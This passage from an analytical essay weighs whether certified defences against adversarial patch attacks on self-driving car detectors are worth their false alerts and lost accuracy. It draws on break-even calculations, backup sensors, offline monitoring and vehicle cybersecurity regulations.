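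The true share of encounters that are attacked is unknown, but it is probably far below the break-even share of 1 in 10,000 today. If Waymo's cars averaged 30 mph and ten encounters an hour, their 271 million driverless miles would include about 90 million encounters, and at the break-even share about 9,000 of those would have been attacked. Failed attacks could have gone unnoticed, but thousands of attacks would probably have left some public trace. A defence is therefore currently hard to justify by past attacks unless its needless interventions are very rare or very mild.

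### Most alerts would be false

DetectorGuard's alerts are also hard to use because attacks are rare. Suppose one frame in a million is under attack and every attacked frame triggers an alert. With a false alert rate of 0.2%, a million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, would produce one real alert and 2,000 false ones. If attacks triggered only the guaranteed alerts, about 1 alert in 8,300 would be real for distant patches, where DetectorGuard certified 24.2% of KITTI objects in the later tests with YOLOR.

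For half of the alerts to be real, attacked frames would have to be as common as false alerts, at 1 in 500. Warnings tend to do more harm than good when fewer than 70% of them are real, and reaching 70% would require about 1 frame in 210 to be under attack. If one frame in a million were under attack, only 1 alert in 200 would be real, even with a tenfold lower false alert rate.

An attack would usually affect many frames in a row, so a car could give more weight to alerts that persist across frames. But false alerts can persist too, and a bush that causes one could cause another the next day. Combining reports from many cars would reveal places with repeated alerts, but someone would have to look at the images to tell which places contain a patch.

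ObjectSeeker doesn't require anyone to decide whether an attack occurred, but because attacks are rare, nearly all the extra boxes it produces on an empty road would still be mistakes.

### The case for adopting a defence anyway

In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues call on companies and researchers to start moving certified defences into real systems, and hope that certified robustness will become a "future standard" for vehicles. They argue mainly that a defence without a proof can fail unexpectedly, which is unacceptable in a car.

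They do not claim that current methods are ready. They ask industry how much clean accuracy it can give up and how much delay it can accept, and they regard drops of ten points or more as a sign that a model is partly broken even without an attack. The losses on KITTI are far smaller. Their call supports road trials more convincingly than immediate deployment, since trials would measure the intervention rate, which is missing from the break-even calculation.

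In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that attackers would bother with adversarial examples. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. Doing so requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down or go missing without an attacker, so a self-driving car must cope with their absence anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore see no obvious benefit in a sign classifier that resists small changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

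This objection is strong for stop signs, and the sabotage of Waymo's cars supports it. But a bag over a sign also hides it from human drivers, who may report it, whereas a patterned sticker can leave the sign readable to them. The objection is also weaker for pedestrians. Blocking a car's view of everyone at a crossing would take a large and obvious obstacle, while a poster across the road might hide them from the detector without attracting attention.

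A second reply is that attackers can copy a successful pattern, and all cars with the same software may share the weakness. Waymo now drives about four million miles a week, according to Stumpf. Under the earlier assumptions, a fleet of that size would have about 190,000 encounters a day, or 70 million a year. If ObjectSeeker saved 82% of objects from a distant poster, the break-even share would be 1 in 82,000, or about 850 attacked encounters a year. One poster that affected 100 encounters a day for a week would nearly reach that number, so a low attack rate in the past is weak evidence of a low rate next year.

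The calculation assumes that the poster works every time, which the tests on commercial cars suggest would be difficult to achieve. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a system succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. They add that regular retraining can stop an old attack from working. A company could also remove the poster or avoid the street once it knew about the attack. A copied poster would therefore be most dangerous in the first few days, when a defence already in the car would be worth most.

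Other sensors offer a different kind of protection. Ismail points out that a self-driving car that misses a covered stop sign can still sense cross traffic and brake. Lidar and radar would detect many pedestrians hidden from the camera by a printed pattern.

Such backup weakens the case for a certified defence. Suppose other sensors prevent 99 of every 100 collisions that a hidden object would otherwise cause. The average harm of a miss then falls to a hundredth, and the break-even share in the first worked example rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the car also uses those sensors to reject 99 of every 100 false alerts, the share returns to 1 in 10,000. A car that relies on cameras alone gains the most protection from a certified defence but cannot reject false alerts in this way.

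Lidar has its own weaknesses, which *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) reviews. Combining sensors does not always help either, since Bhupathiraju and colleagues' attacks on stereo cameras also targeted a model that combined stereo images with lidar. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack that disturbs a lidar or camera by covering it with tape. An attacker would have to touch each car, so this method is much harder to use against a whole fleet than a poster is.

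### Partial deployment

Protecting only some frames saves computation but does not necessarily improve the balance of benefit and harm. If checking one frame in ten cuts both needless interventions and objects saved to a tenth, the break-even share stays the same.

Traffic signs may be an exception because many cars keep detected signs in memory. If the defence finds a stop sign in one protected frame, that could defeat an attack that hides the sign in every other frame. A car at 30 mph covers the last 50 metres before a sign in 3.7 seconds, enough time for several protected frames. However, Wang and colleagues showed the signs for at least one second, so it is unclear whether a single frame would be enough. Memory also makes mistakes last longer. If ObjectSeeker drew a false "stop sign" box in one frame, the car might keep it in memory until it had passed the spot.

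Protecting only the step that reads signs would need less computation, but the available results are poor. Saxena and colleagues' specially trained classifier certified 60% of German sign images and lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy. If every misread sign did equal harm, about 9% of signs would have to be under attack for this protection to prevent as much harm as it caused. These results are for single images, and a car that combined several views might do better. Signs also stay in one place, so a fleet could check whether a sign its cars detected yesterday has disappeared today.

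An offline monitor looks more promising. The car would drive with its ordinary detector and save some of its images, and the company would later run ObjectSeeker on them. Extra boxes could not make the car brake, and the long running time would not matter. If ObjectSeeker found a pedestrian the ordinary detector had missed, the company could check the lidar data and, if necessary, have someone look at the image.

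Such a monitor could not save the first person a patch endangered, but it could reveal a poster affecting many cars. It would also find ordinary missed detections, so it would be useful even if nobody attacked. DetectorGuard would suit this job less well because, at 72 false alerts an hour, it would produce about 1.4 million a day across a fleet of Waymo's size.

Monitoring can also provide evidence about the attack rate, which would otherwise be a guess. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions to get a probable upper limit on the share under attack. If reviewers examined 30,000 randomly chosen encounters and found no patch, the company could be 95% confident that the share was below 1 in 10,000. At ten encounters an hour, this would take about 3,000 hours of recorded driving, which a fleet of Waymo's size collects in a few hours. The sample would have to include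 encounters in which the car detected nothing, and the result would not rule out new attacks later.

### What cybersecurity rules ask

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cyber risks. Before a vehicle type is approved, its manufacturer must assess the cyber risks to that type and take proportionate measures against them. The manufacturer must also monitor for attacks on vehicles in use and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not use UN vehicle regulations.

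The regulation's list of threats mostly covers servers, communications, software updates and access to the vehicle's systems. It does not name adversarial patches, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. A manufacturer of automated cars therefore has good reason to assess patch attacks, although the regulation does not require a certified defence or set a minimum certified recall.

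ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, gives a method for such an assessment. Engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is. They may judge feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access an attacker would need. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

Hiding a pedestrian would rate as severe. Feasibility is harder to judge. Printing a patch is cheap and anyone can reach a public road, but designing one that works on a particular car takes skill and often inside knowledge. The two stickers that worked every time on one commercial car show that attackers can sometimes use public detectors in place of that knowledge. The feasibility rating depends on how difficult an attack is rather than how often it has happened, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss patches because there are no recorded attacks. It can still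 accept the risk if it gives its reasons and keeps watching for changes. An offline monitor would help it do so and provide evidence for the monitoring that Regulation 155 requires.
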